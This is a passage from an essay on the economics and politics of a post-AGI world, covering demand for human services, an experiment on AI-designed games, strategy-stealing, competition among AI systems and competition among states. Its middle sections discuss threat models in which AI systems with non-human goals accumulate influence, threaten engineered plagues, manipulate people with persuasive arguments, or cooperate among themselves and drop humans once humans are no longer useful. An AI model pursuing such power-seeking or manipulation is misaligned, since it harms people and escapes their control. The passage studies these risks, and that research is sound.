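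| 1.2 | 15.8 times | 32% |
| 1 | 10 times | 20% |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 13% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 6% |

Human services grow as a share of the economy only if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, people still buy more of them, but the share produced by machines grows.

Imas thinks the elasticity is well above 1. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap was wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. But these categories are a rough guide, because part of a restaurant bill pays for the building and part of a university's appeal is the degree. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas said economists don't know the elasticities and need a "Manhattan Project for data".

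AI would also change how the cost disease works. In Baumol and Bowen's account, musicians' pay rises because they could take factory jobs instead. If machines run the factories, musicians lose that alternative, and some former factory workers may become musicians themselves. Musicians' pay would then depend on how much audiences want human musicians. Imas calls the cost disease "a feature, not a bug" because it would keep spending and jobs in human services, but it can do so only while demand for those services is strong.

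### Can machines keep offering something new?

Philip Trammell, the other economist in Patel's interview, expects wages to shrink towards zero as a share of all income, though not necessarily in absolute terms. He explains why in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), but he begins with a model that supports Imas. In it, people get wellbeing $u$ from machine-made goods $K$ and human services $L$:

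$$u = 10\,(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L})$$

Machines can provide up to 10 units of wellbeing, and human services can add only 1 more. If $L$ stays at 1 while $K$ grows, and prices reflect what one more unit is worth to consumers, spending divides as follows:

| Machine-made goods ($K$) | Share of spending that goes to human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

People in this model have only a mild taste for human services, but they run out of uses for machine-made goods. Once they own a huge number of clothes and appliances, they would rather have a concert ticket than twice as many. In general, labour's share rises if each doubling of machine-made goods cuts the value of one more unit by more than half, and falls if the cut is less than half.

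Trammell thinks the share of spending that goes to human work will fall because people keep inventing new things to want. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they could use, and would spend the rest of their income on singers. People today spend almost nothing on singers because they would rather buy newer inventions, such as cars and phones. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US GDP. Intelligent machines could speed up invention, so people might never run out of new machine-made goods to buy.

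Imas answered in the interview that singers are the wrong comparison. Doctors spend much of their day on insurance forms and calls to drug companies. If AI did all of that, and patients would still pay more to have a person give them the diagnosis and support them, he would count the doctor as part of the relational sector. He estimates that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. But most of those people have jobs at least partly because no machine could do the work. The growth of nursing and teaching over the past century therefore can't show how much people will pay for a human once a machine can do the job equally well.

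Trammell's argument about time is more troubling for non-market goods. A free ticket to a dull film is worth nothing to someone with a better way to spend the evening. He puts this into a second model, in which $L$ is the fraction of a person's time that goes to human services and $N$ is the quality of what machines offer:

$$u = (1-L)\,N\,(1-e^{-K}) + L$$

Once $N(1-e^{-K})$ is above 1, an hour with the machine is worth more than an hour with the human. The person then spends no time on human services, even if they are free. Trammell mentions another economist's suggestion that this helps explain falling birth rates, since raising a child is about as much fun as ever while the alternatives keep improving. The same could happen to friendship, which takes little money but a lot of time. But the model treats an hour with a friend and an hour with a machine as two amounts of the same thing.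 People who value their friends for their own sake may keep seeing them even when a machine would be more fun.

The economist Pascual Restrepo's "We Won't Be Missed" (2025) also predicts that labour's share will fall to zero. Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it could do without. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the rest. The title refers to his prediction that growth would then barely change if everyone stopped working. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. But if customers insist on a human nurse, no amount of computing power can replace her, and her pay could rise above that value.

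Even so, nurses could earn more than they do now. If the economy grew a hundredfold while labour's share of income fell from 60% to 5%, total wages would still be about eight times today's level. That could pay for more human care than ever, unless higher land and energy prices absorbed the gain.

### Measurable and unmeasurable work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, divide the economy by whether people can measure results. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and data accumulate, with the cost of checking the machine's work, which falls much more slowly because checking takes experienced people's time. Where results are easy to measure, machines take over and the price of the work falls towards the cost of running them, however much skill the work used to require.

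In Catalini and colleagues' account, people earn money in two other ways. Some check what machines produce and take responsibility for it, as a doctor might sign off a diagnosis. Others work in the "unmeasurable economy", where a product's value depends on who made it, how rare it is or what it means to the buyer. Catalini and colleagues expect an "intimacy premium" for services in which one person gives another their full attention. Painting went through a similar change in the nineteenth century, when cameras made accurate pictures cheap and artists turned to Impressionism and abstraction.

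Catalini and colleagues consider both positions precarious. AI keeps making more things measurable, and experts who check its work also create the data that later systems learn from. Firms are automating the simple jobs in which beginners used to learn, so fewer people become experts.

Yet how easily work can be measured mainly determines whether machines can learn to do it, not whether customers want a human to do it. Officials time sprinters to a hundredth of a second, and motorcycles are faster, but crowds still watch people run. An investment in a new company can take ten years to judge, but few investors would mind if a machine chose it. A job may survive for a while because its results are hard to measure, but it lasts longer if customers care who does it.

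### The computer-game experiment

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports three studies of a small market for computer games, with 1,025 American participants. The studies tested whether people make better products than AI working alone, and whether buyers prefer a human maker even if the products are no better.

In Study 1, 296 people each designed three games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as a version of Tetris or Pong, and sent three rounds of instructions to an AI agent that wrote the code. Most of them also watched an AI system design a game without human help. That system wrote one set of instructions for the same coding agent and had no chance to test or improve the result. Participants then became buyers and named the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a new game for at least a minute instead of the plain version. As in the TikTok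 experiment, the price was drawn at random, so they had no reason to misstate what the game was worth to them. Designers earned whatever their buyer had offered.

In Study 2, 180 people from creative industries, including game developers and graphic designers, made games in the same way. In Study 3, 549 new buyers chose among games by amateurs, professionals and the AI. The three studies produced over 1,600 games.

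Buyers in Study 1 offered $0.47 on average for AI-designed games and $0.37 for human-designed ones. Games by professional designers narrowed the gap but did not close it. Buyers in Study 3 rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative than those by amateurs or professionals, and the best human games did not beat the AI's best. Before seeing the AI's idea, amateurs had expected its game to sell for 9 cents less than their own, and professionals had expected 17 cents less.

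Telling buyers who had designed a game made no clear difference to their offers. Across the studies, they offered 6.8 cents more for AI games when they didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. In Study 1 alone, the gap fell from 11.8 cents to 7.5, but a change that small could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the combined results suggests that knowing the designer could have raised offers for a human-made game by as much as 7 cents or lowered them by as much as 5. The experiment therefore makes a large premium for human-made games unlikely, at least for games like these, but it can't rule out a premium about as big as the AI games' lead.

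Buyers who did not know whether a human or an AI had designed a game could not tell. They put the chance that a human had designed it at 59.3% for AI games and 58.2% for human ones. Telling buyers that their money would go to the person who made the game did not make them more willing to pay.

### What the designers lost

In Study 1, 87.5% of designers enjoyed the work at least moderately, 48.6% said they "loved" it, and 80.7% were at least moderately proud of their game. Designers were willing to pay for a link to their own game after 71.5% of the design tasks, and to pay to have it on a public website after 81.0%.

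Conlon and Schwardmann also report that designers would have given up $0.41 on average to design a game rather than skip the task. But skipping it also meant losing the buyer's payment, which designers expected to be about $0.52, so the offers for links and websites are better evidence that people valued the work itself.

GDP counts what consumers spend on games and what designers earn, but not how much designers enjoy the work. As Conlon and Schwardmann point out, if AI made all the games, the country would look richer even though people had lost work they valued. Watching AI do the work may also make it less rewarding, since designers who had done so made better games but seemed slightly less proud of them.

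In "Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work" (2022), Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs considered what a society should do about such losses. In their model, as machines produce more income and human labour becomes less valuable, society should phase out work, starting with people who produce little and don't enjoy their jobs. People who like working could carry on for its own sake if they had another income. If work also brings benefits that people overlook or that go to others, such as social ties and political stability, the government should encourage it for as long as those benefits last.

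On this view, a carpenter who no longer needs wages can keep making chairs. But she may have liked her job partly because someone needed the chairs, so making ones that nobody wants might be a poor replacement for it. Many designers in the games experiment would pay to show their work to strangers, which suggests that an audience matters even to people who enjoy making things.

### Where people do prefer a human

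Imas and Graelin Mandel found a clearer preference for human work when people bid real money for printed artworks. Telling bidders that a print was the only copy, rather than one of many, raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and of an AI-generated one by 21%. The 21% figure is less certain, because Imas said in the interview that uniqueness made no difference to AI prints. He also said that bidders valued a unique print much more when a person had made it. His explanation is that people assume AI could always produce another.

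People also preferred human work in several other experiments. In a 2023 study led by Lucas Bellaiche, participants saw paintings made by AI, some of them labelled as the work of a person. They liked the paintings with that label better and judged them more beautiful and profound. Armin Granulo and colleagues found in 2021 that people prefer human labour to robot labour more strongly for products that express something about the owner. Christoph Fuchs and colleagues reported in 2015 that people are keener to buy handmade gifts for those they love than for more distant acquaintances.

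Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference in emotional support. They gave 6,282 people sympathetic replies to their problems, all written by AI, and people found the replies more caring and supportive when they believed a human had sent them. Neither this study nor Bellaiche's asked people to pay, so they show a preference but not how much people would pay for it.

The type of good probably explains much of the difference. Someone who spends a minute playing a game made by a stranger gets some fun and little else. A painting on the wall can remind its owner of the artist, and a handmade gift shows that the giver made an effort. A patient who tells a nurse that he is afraid wants her to care, and a machine may not give him that even if it replies with the same words.

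The labels may also explain part of it. Buyers in the games experiment chose between an AI working alone and "another participant who worked with an AI", so neither game was made by a human alone. If any use of AI makes a product seem easy to copy, as Imas's art experiment suggests, the human games had lost some appeal. Conlon and Schwardmann add that buyers might have cared more if they had known the designer personally.

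Human services therefore seem safest where the customer meets the person, or where the product reflects something about whoever made or gave it. A therapist or a wedding singer would be much better protected than a designer of phone games. Many enjoyable jobs remain exposed, because most people who write, draw or program for a living never meet their customers.

### Who could afford human services?

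People can pay for human services only if they have an income. When Patel interviewed the two economists, he pointed out that people who earn money by serving one another also spend some of it on machine-made goods. Machines don't buy human services, so that money doesn't automatically return to the people who provide them.

Suppose the members of a community live by selling services to each other and spend a fraction $m$ of their income on machine-made food, power and medicine. Each year an amount $D$ comes in from outside, through dividends, benefits or wealthy customers. The community's total income then settles at:

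$$Y = \frac{D}{m}$$

If $D$ is $6,000 per person and $m$ is 0.3, average income is $20,000, of which $14,000 comes from members' work for each other. If $D$ is zero, income shrinks to nothing. The members could still cut one another's hair and teach one another's children, but they could not buy food from the machines. Cheap machine-made goods could help by lowering $m$. If $m$ fell to 0.1, the same $6,000 would support an income of $60,000.

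Human services can therefore multiply an income from outside but cannot replace it. Imas's argument holds for most people only if ownership or benefits are widely spread. Otherwise the relational sector might consist largely of poor people serving rich ones. Even rich customers might not spend enough. Trammell expects the people who never tire of accumulating wealth to save the most and eventually own most of it, and they might prefer to invest in more data centres rather than hire more chefs.

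### Would paid attention be the real thing?

Even a thriving relational sector could fail to preserve what people cared about. Willemyns, in *At least you're likable*, compares such a sector to an episode of *Black Mirror* in which everyone rates everyone else out of five stars, and the ratings decide where people can live and work. The characters become relentlessly sweet to one another because they need high ratings. Willemyns agrees that people will make themselves more likeable if they are paid for their presence, but doubts that the result would be so bleak. Employers have always rewarded some traits over others, and people might compete in many small circles with different standards instead of under a single score.

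Small circles would give people more ways to succeed, but someone who depends on being liked may still find it hard to be honest. A therapist who needs good reviews has a reason to avoid telling a client something unwelcome, much as training on users' ratings can push a chatbot to avoid it. The work could also be tiring. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild showed in *The Managed Heart* (1983) that airlines required flight attendants to produce warm feelings as part of the job, and that this could leave them unsure which of their feelings were their own.

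Imas thinks demand for human-made goods will keep rising, and the relational sector with it, partly because people want what others can't have. In his experiments with Kristóf Madarász, people would pay about twice as much for an identical product when they learned that randomly chosen others could not get it. This kind of demand could keep artists in work for a long time, but not everyone can have something exclusive. A society that spent more and more on exclusive goods might employ many people without making anyone feel better off.

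Exclusivity matters less as a motive in care. A frightened patient doesn't want the nurse's attention because other patients lack it. But the relational sector covers only what a customer can buy, which leaves out some of what people get from each other. A family could hire a human cook instead of a robot and still not eat together.

Even if people keep paying for human services, how much room they leave for friendship and good care could depend on what employers do with the time that machines save. Imas's doctor might use it to stay and talk with her patients, or the hospital might give her three times as many. If patients can't tell which hospitals offer longer visits until they are already in the room, those hospitals may have higher costs without attracting more patients.

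## Can good values hold their own among competing AI systems?

Even if machines did nearly all the work, people who owned AI systems could pay for human nurses and teachers out of what those systems earned. If these systems reliably did what their owners wanted, a woman who cared about her family, her language and her village choir could use hers to earn money and spend it on all three. She could keep doing this as long as her system did about as well as those of owners who cared about none of these things.

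### Copying a rival's strategy

One reason to expect good values to hold their own is that the people who hold them can use their AI systems to do whatever their rivals' systems do to get rich. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considered an AI with goals that no human shares. He supposed that for any strategy it could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a matching one and gain about as much.

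The name comes from a mathematical argument about two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

Christiano's assumption is about "flexible influence", which includes money, land, computing power and anything else an owner can later use for any purpose. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would first build power stations, invest well and defend its property, leaving most of the paperclips until the end. A rival who wanted choirs could do the same and pay for them at the end. If people started with 99% of the world's resources and the paperclip-maker with 1%, each could expect to finish with about the share it started with.

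In the earlier example of two groups with equal wealth, the slower-growing one could have kept its 50% share for fifty years by reinvesting everything and taking its long holidays afterwards. But by then its children would have grown up, and few of its friendships would have survived the neglect. People who value friendship, family life or a living language have to spend time and money on them throughout, so they can't fully copy a rival who reinvests everything and spends later.

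Christiano accepts that this could matter. Suppose the AI with 1% of resources spends all of them on gaining future influence, while people spend only a tenth of their 99%. The AI's share of the total effort is then:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 9.9} \approx 9\%$$

He treats this as a one-time loss and adds that a majority could recover some of it by taxing savers. But if people's spending on the present keeps rising with their wealth, as in the example of the two groups, their share keeps falling.

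The assumption also works better for large groups than for small ones. Some strategies depend on finding partners who share one's values, so a group can copy them only if its own values are just as common. Christiano concludes that a majority can copy a minority's strategies, but not the other way round. Speakers of a small language therefore can't rely on the assumption as much as English speakers can.

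People may also be unable to copy a plan they don't understand. Wei Dai argued in reply to Christiano that an AI system that follows its owner's wishes may also follow her mistaken ones, and so lose to a system acting for itself. Christiano answered that the owner could give a very general instruction, such as to gather resources and keep her in control of them. That answer depends on the system understanding what it means for her to stay in control, since she may not be able to tell whether she is.

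Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true and lists eleven ways it could fail, but he considers it a good enough approximation to start from. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* points out that several of these failures favor some goals over others. AI systems and institutions are easier to build for goals that are easy to check, and people are easier to get to cooperate on simple goals. Someone who wants revenue therefore has an advantage over someone who wants people to have good friends.

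People with many different aims may also find it harder to act together than AI systems with one shared aim. Christiano suggests that groups could pool their resources and hold a lottery to decide who directs them. Each group's expected influence stays the same, and the combined resources can be directed toward a single aim. This might suit someone with plans for whole galaxies, but the choir would be worse off, because it would give up a secure hall for a small chance of far more than it could use.

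### Rivals who would sign an agreement and rivals who wouldn't

In the 2025 talk that separated labour from the values directing it, Carlsmith asked whether good values could still lose even if AI systems served them as well as any other values. He thinks people often confuse two problems. One is competition that leaves every party worse off than some available alternative would, as with Alexander's fish farmers or two countries in an arms race. Since nobody wants the bad result, everyone has a reason to sign an agreement that prevents it. Carlsmith is optimistic that such agreements can prevent many of these results.

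The other problem is competition in which one side's values give it an advantage. An agreement doesn't solve this, because the winner is happy with the result. Carlsmith's main example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake.

Suppose such an agent reaches a new galaxy and burns all of it to travel 1% faster to the next one. A rival that wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people could copy this only by destroying that galaxy. Even the paperclip-maker wouldn't do it, since it needs the material for paperclips. If whoever arrives first keeps everything, a 1% advantage could settle every close race. The paperclip-maker would gladly agree to go slower and waste less, but the locust-like agent would refuse because it wants to burn resources quickly. Similarly, the fish farmers would struggle to agree on keeping their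 water clean if one of them liked it dirty.

During questions, Carlsmith regretted the word "locust" and suggested "power maximizer" instead. He also admits that he chose this example to make good values lose, and that real competition might never produce such an agent. But he thinks competition favours milder versions too, because an agent that comes to value growth or power for its own sake may outcompete agents that want it for something else. Trammell's savers, who end up owning most things because they keep saving instead of spending, would be a human example.

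### Scruples, dependants and persuasion

Good values can also be a handicap against rivals that aren't like locusts. An agent that refuses to lie or steal can't copy the tactics of a rival that does both. Sometimes the winning strategy may involve tyranny or great suffering, which a good agent would want to avoid and its rival wouldn't mind. Carlsmith points out that the record of free societies doing better than dictatorships, which people often cite in reply, covers only about a hundred years and a few of the possible political systems.

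People are also fragile. Christiano notes that an AI that cared only about paperclips could gain an advantage over humanity by threatening to release an engineered plague, though machines depend on complex infrastructure that an enemy could attack too. In principle, a friendly AI could put some people into cold storage until the danger passed. This would interrupt shared activities such as family dinners and choir practice. Christiano thinks it would almost certainly be unnecessary, and most people would hate it.

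In another of his examples, 1% of agents don't mind destruction and threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99% have no way to copy the threat.

A society that takes time to ask whether a new technology is good for people may fall behind one that doesn't, even if the faster society would regret its choice on reflection. Making sure that successors share one's values also takes effort, just as handing on a tradition does. An agent that cares what its successors value has to check each new version, while one that doesn't care can copy and redesign itself freely.

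Finally, some values may be easier to spread than others. Christiano imagines that a simple goal, such as making the universe as complex as possible, might be easier to argue for than a subtle mix of human concerns. An AI could search through huge numbers of arguments until it found one that converted people. People could protect their values by cutting off most contact with others, but those who care most about friendship would then lose the friendships they wanted to protect.

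Good values are at a disadvantage only if a rival without these handicaps becomes strong enough to matter. A questioner at the talk observed that agents with bad values might also have dependants, or scruples that limit them, and Carlsmith agreed.

### If defence is easier than attack

A slow-growing group could survive among much faster ones if it could defend what it already had. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence will be easier than attack in space. If so, locust-like agents could take empty galaxies but not occupied ones. On this view, letting them compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation.

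The 80% is one commenter's guess about technology that doesn't exist. Carlsmith said he was surprised by how confident people were about space warfare, and didn't share their confidence. The commenter also described two dangers that strong defences might not remove. A race to launch space probes could penalise anyone who stopped to reflect, and some physical process might let even a weak agent destroy everything.

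On Earth, property law can substitute for strong defences as long as courts enforce it. Christiano notes that a large majority can also stop a harmful minority instead of copying it. Carlsmith likewise thinks the best futures would require limits on competition, though the powers needed to enforce them frighten him.

### How competition could produce kindness

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued the opposite in a talk in December 2025. He said that harsh competition produced affection, fairness and curiosity because creatures that cooperated did better than those that didn't. If competition among AI systems resembled the competition that shaped people, it might produce similar values.

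He began with plankton, which compete fiercely for light and food in a sea that offers much the same conditions over vast areas. If competition always left a single winner, one perfect species should have replaced the rest long ago, but there are a great many. A creature that puts more energy into one ability has less for others, and each new species creates opportunities for others to live on it or beside it.

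Another reason is what biologists call frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy's success depends on how common it is. When one species becomes very numerous, others gain more by exploiting its weaknesses, so its advantage shrinks.

A standard model shows how this works, here with invented numbers. Suppose AI systems meet in pairs to compete for a contract worth 4. Two peaceful systems split it and get 2 each. An aggressive system takes all 4 from a peaceful one. Two aggressive systems fight, which costs each of them 3 on average. If a fraction $p$ of systems are aggressive, the average results are:

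$$\text{aggressive: } -3p + 4(1-p) = 4 - 7p$$

$$\text{peaceful: } 2(1-p) = 2 - 2p$$

Aggressive systems do better than peaceful ones while fewer than 40% of systems are aggressive, and worse above that share, so the population settles at 40% aggressive. This supports Millidge's claim that competition need not leave only ruthless agents. It also shows a limit to that claim, because every system then scores 1.2 on average, compared with 2 if they were all peaceful.

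Millidge explains human feelings in a similar way. Affection keeps allies together, anger leads people to punish cheats, and envy discourages anyone from becoming too powerful. Curiosity and play help a creature discover things it would otherwise miss. Rules such as "do not steal" save people from working out each time whether a theft would eventually bring retaliation. He even doubts that sheltering people from competition protects their values, since without pressure those values might drift in random directions that few would welcome.

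### When cooperation pays

The prisoner's dilemma is a simple way to see when competition favours cooperation. Two AI systems trade with each other, and each can either keep its promises or cheat. One system's payoffs are:

| | Partner keeps its promises | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| System keeps its promises | 3 | 0 |
| System cheats | 5 | 1 |

If they deal only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. So both cheat and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each.

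Now suppose that after each deal there is a probability $\delta$ that they will deal again, and that each stops cooperating for good once the other cheats. A system that always keeps its promises expects to earn 3 per round, for a total of $3/(1-\delta)$. A system that cheats gets 5 once and then 1 in each later round. Keeping promises is at least as good if:

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

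This simplifies to $\delta \ge 0.5$. If the chance of another deal is 90%, honesty earns 30 in total and cheating earns 14. If the chance is 30%, honesty earns about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4.

Never forgiving is risky in practice, because one misunderstanding would end a good relationship. Many people prefer tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. A system facing tit for tat could collect 5 every other round by cheating, so cooperation requires a higher chance of another deal than it does under never forgiving, at least two-thirds with these payoffs.

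Cooperation may never start, even when it would be stable once established. If two systems expect each other to cheat, both will cheat, and neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

### Which AI societies would meet the conditions

Millidge lists several conditions for cooperative values to develop. Agents need roughly similar power, repeated dealings, memories and reputations, something to gain from trade, and limits on how much they can calculate. They must also be able to communicate and catch cheats.

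AI systems might make better use of repeated dealings and reputation than people do. They don't grow old, and they could remember a betrayal from sixty years ago. They might also inspect one another's internal workings, which would make lying very difficult. But an operator can copy, rename or delete a system in moments, so a bad reputation may not follow the system that earned it. If a system that cheats can always return under a new name, each deal is effectively a one-off.

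Gains from trade between AI systems depend on their goals. People want many things at different times, so almost any two people can find something to exchange. A system whose only goal was to make paperclips would compete for steel with one whose only goal was to make staples. They could agree to share the steel, but they would have fewer ways to benefit each other than two people do.

The hardest condition to meet may be that the systems have similar power. Millidge observes that a system can be stronger than any other without being stronger than all of them together. Such a system still has reason to fear a coalition and stay on good terms with the others, but a system that could defeat all the others at once would not. Systems might also merge into larger and larger minds until only one was left.

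The condition about calculation is easy to overlook. People keep most promises out of habit or feeling, partly because working out when to cheat takes too much effort. A system with enough computing power could work it out every time. Millidge thinks it might conclude that it should never cheat, and that such systems could build something recognisable as a civilisation. But they would keep promises only as a policy, without being committed to it, and would stop as soon as they calculated that cheating was better.

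These conditions would make cooperation most likely among many long-lived systems with different owners, lasting identities, similar strength and the ability to inspect one another. Cooperation would be much less likely if one developer's systems were far stronger than the rest, or if most systems were short-lived copies that nobody could trace.

### Cooperation that leaves people out

AI systems could meet every condition among themselves and still have no reason to include humans. In the model, each party gets 1 per round after cooperation breaks down. An AI system that fell out with people might get much more, because it could go on trading with other AI systems. If $P$ is what it earns each round without people, it does better by keeping its promises to them only if:

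$$\delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-P}$$

| What the AI system earns per round without people | Chance of another deal needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 2.5 | 80% |
| 3 or more | No chance is high enough |

An AI system has no selfish reason to treat people well once they have nothing to offer that it can't get elsewhere, even if it is certain to deal with them forever. Kulveit and colleagues fear that firms and governments will also have less reason to treat people well once they no longer need them as workers and taxpayers. Under the model, people would have more hope if they could still do something that AI systems needed, or if other AI systems punished those that cheated people.

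Several readers raised this objection when Millidge posted his talk online. One pointed to how humans, who cooperate extremely well with each other, have treated other animals. Another compared a society of machines to a world of corporations. A corporation can make agreements and keep a good reputation, which is useful to people, but few would value a world that contained only corporations.

A third reader distinguished caring about friendship for its own sake from acting like a friend because it is useful. People care about friendship for its own sake because evolution gave them feelings that persist even when a friendship stops being useful. An AI that reasoned well about strategy could get the benefits of alliances without such feelings. It would be like Raz's man who would drop his friend for $10 million, though it might do so for much less.

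In reply, Millidge agreed that competition doesn't always produce goodness, and that cooperation among AI systems might not involve humans or resemble what people think of as good. This is a major concession, because his argument then gives a reason to expect some kind of cooperation, but not necessarily the kind that would keep people safe.

Millidge has other reasons for hope. Today's language models learn from human writing, so they begin with a detailed understanding of human values, although understanding a value doesn't mean holding it. If most AI systems did care about people, they could join forces against the few that didn't. He also suggests connecting human brains directly to computers so that people could take part in AI society on more equal terms. That would preserve people's influence by changing them a great deal, so someone who mainly wanted to keep ordinary family life might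 not consider it a success.

Richard Ngo, another speaker on life after AGI, accepts that future beings will differ enormously in power. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he proposed that they aim for healthy unequal relationships, like those between parents and children. This is a better model than trade for people who have nothing to sell. But parents look after a baby because they love it, not because it could retaliate, so the comparison works only if AI systems or their owners already care about people.

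### Would competing states keep serving their citizens?

States also compete, and AI may change which kinds of state do well. At the same workshop in July 2025, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe on how technology can pressure states into treating their citizens worse. According to Rylan Schaeffer's notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025), MacInnes argued that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so competition selects among institutions. An apparently harmless technology can then reduce wellbeing if it gives an advantage to states that treat their people badly. Schaeffer, who was in the audience, couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or "clearly wrong".

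MacInnes and colleagues had set out a similar model in a 2024 paper, *Anarchy as Architect*. The essay series The Intelligence Curse summarises two of its historical examples. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite had bronze weapons, and that elite dominated both the battlefield and society. Iron later let rulers arm much larger armies of ordinary men, and power and wealth became less concentrated.

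To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a typical state gives its citizens a welfare of 7 and has a strength of 6, and a state survives only if it is at least 80% as strong as the strongest. AI then makes two new arrangements possible. A generous state could have a welfare of 9 and a strength of 6. A harsh state, which replaces its workers and soldiers with machines and neglects its people, could have a welfare of 3 and a strength of 9. Everyone would be better off if every state became generous. But once one state becomes harsh, the others need a strength of at least 7.2 to survive, so they have to become harsh too.

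If rulers care about their citizens, this competition leaves everyone worse off, so they all have reason to agree to stay generous. A ruler who wanted power for its own sake would be more like Carlsmith's locusts and might refuse.

Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, responded to MacInnes in the next talk, which *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* calls a "direct rebuttal". He used evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread when successful ones are copied, to argue that if only two states compete, there is an equilibrium in which both maintain their citizens' welfare.

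The prisoner's dilemma suggests why having only two states might help. If one broke their agreement, the other would know who was responsible and could retaliate in kind. Among twenty states, a harsh one might conquer a neighbour before the others responded, and each of them might leave the rest to stop it. Patell's result could be useful if two countries controlled nearly all the most capable AI. But states might not reach an equilibrium that maintains welfare even if one exists, and the two talks don't show which outcome is more likely.

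History gives optimists some support. Marx saw the misery of early industrial workers and predicted that capitalism would end in crisis. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that he was wrong because democratic governments built welfare states, which nobody could have predicted in detail. Wages are now far higher than in his time, inequality is lower, and more people share political power. People today may be equally bad at foreseeing how institutions will respond to AI.

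But the industrial states that made these reforms needed healthy, educated workers. According to The Intelligence Curse, what makes a country strong now also makes its people's lives good, but this fortunate match may not last. If the match explains most of the progress since Marx, his mistake gives little comfort about an economy that doesn't need workers, unless democratic institutions can protect people after the match ends. Pensioners' success in keeping their benefits is some evidence that these institutions can.

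After the 2025 workshop, its organisers wrote that they had still not heard any especially plausible account of how human interests would be respected after AGI, and that the best plan seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, which announced a third workshop for May 2026, still listed among its questions how political systems could adapt once humans were no longer necessary.

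### Which values are useful to competitors?

Competitors have good reasons to keep promises, remember who helped them and punish cheats, so some form of these habits will probably survive in any society of roughly equal agents. Fairness is useful for the same reasons, but mainly towards those who could otherwise leave or fight back. Curiosity also helps, because an agent that never explores will miss better ways of doing things. But a very capable system might explore only when it expected to gain, which would leave out much of what people enjoy about learning.

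Consciousness is harder to judge. Carlsmith thinks it might come with any mind that can model itself and the world, in which case a great deal of it would survive even very harsh competition. But it might instead be an inessential trait that competition removes. He is more doubtful that beauty would survive, since missiles and factories work well without being especially beautiful.

Particular songs, jokes and languages give a competitor almost no advantage, but many cost very little. If the slower-growing group in the earlier example had spent 1% of its earnings on such things instead of 20%, it would still have held about 49% of total wealth after fifty years. People could keep a choir going through a long period of competition if the singers kept their homes and incomes.

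Caring for people who can't give anything in return takes a lot of resources and gives an enemy something to threaten. Refusing to lie or exploit others can be a disadvantage for similar reasons. Competition supports these values least, even though people who no longer had economic or military power would depend on them most.

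## What could protect these goods?

People who have nothing to trade have usually relied on law and custom for protection, and societies have strengthened both after earlier economic upheavals. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi described this happening in nineteenth-century Britain. Reformers had built a national market in which people bought and sold labour much as they did cloth. Unlike cloth, labour is part of someone's life and isn't produced for sale, so when its price collapsed, families and villages suffered. People responded by forming unions and demanding factory laws and tariffs. Polanyi called the spread of markets and the resistance to it a "double movement".

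Polanyi pointed out that governments with very different politics passed similar protective laws, which suggests that the market itself created the demand for them. But protection often came late. Handloom weavers' pay was collapsing by the 1820s, and Parliament did not limit women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day until 1847. Resistance could also take a terrible form: Polanyi saw fascism as another response to the market's failures. His history is a good reason to expect people to demand protection from AI, but weaker evidence that they will get it, because nineteenth-century employers and armies still needed the people who were demanding protection.

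### When shops could open on Sundays

Laws against Sunday trading protected churchgoing from the market, and their repeal is a rare test of what happens when such protection ends. American colonies had these laws from 1610, and many states still banned most Sunday shopping in the mid-twentieth century. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the laws but left room to challenge arbitrary ones. Arkansas, for example, let shops sell film and flashbulbs on Sundays but not cameras. Most states repealed their laws over the following decades.

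In *The Church vs. the Mall*, Gruber and Hungerman (2006) used the repeals to study competition for people's time. In their model, a person divides Sunday among church, leisure and work. While shops are closed, people give up little paid work or shopping to attend church. After repeal they give up more, so churchgoing should fall. Donations could also fall, or they could rise because people who work on Sundays have more money to give.

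They compared ten states that repealed their laws between 1973 and 1998 with six states whose laws did not change. Catholics and Protestants in these states had rated their church attendance from 0 (never) to 8 (several times a week). Repeal lowered the average by 0.21 points, or about 5%. The share who went every week fell by 15%, while the share who never went did not change. Regular churchgoers therefore seem to have gone less often without stopping, though the survey sampled different people each year and could not track individuals.

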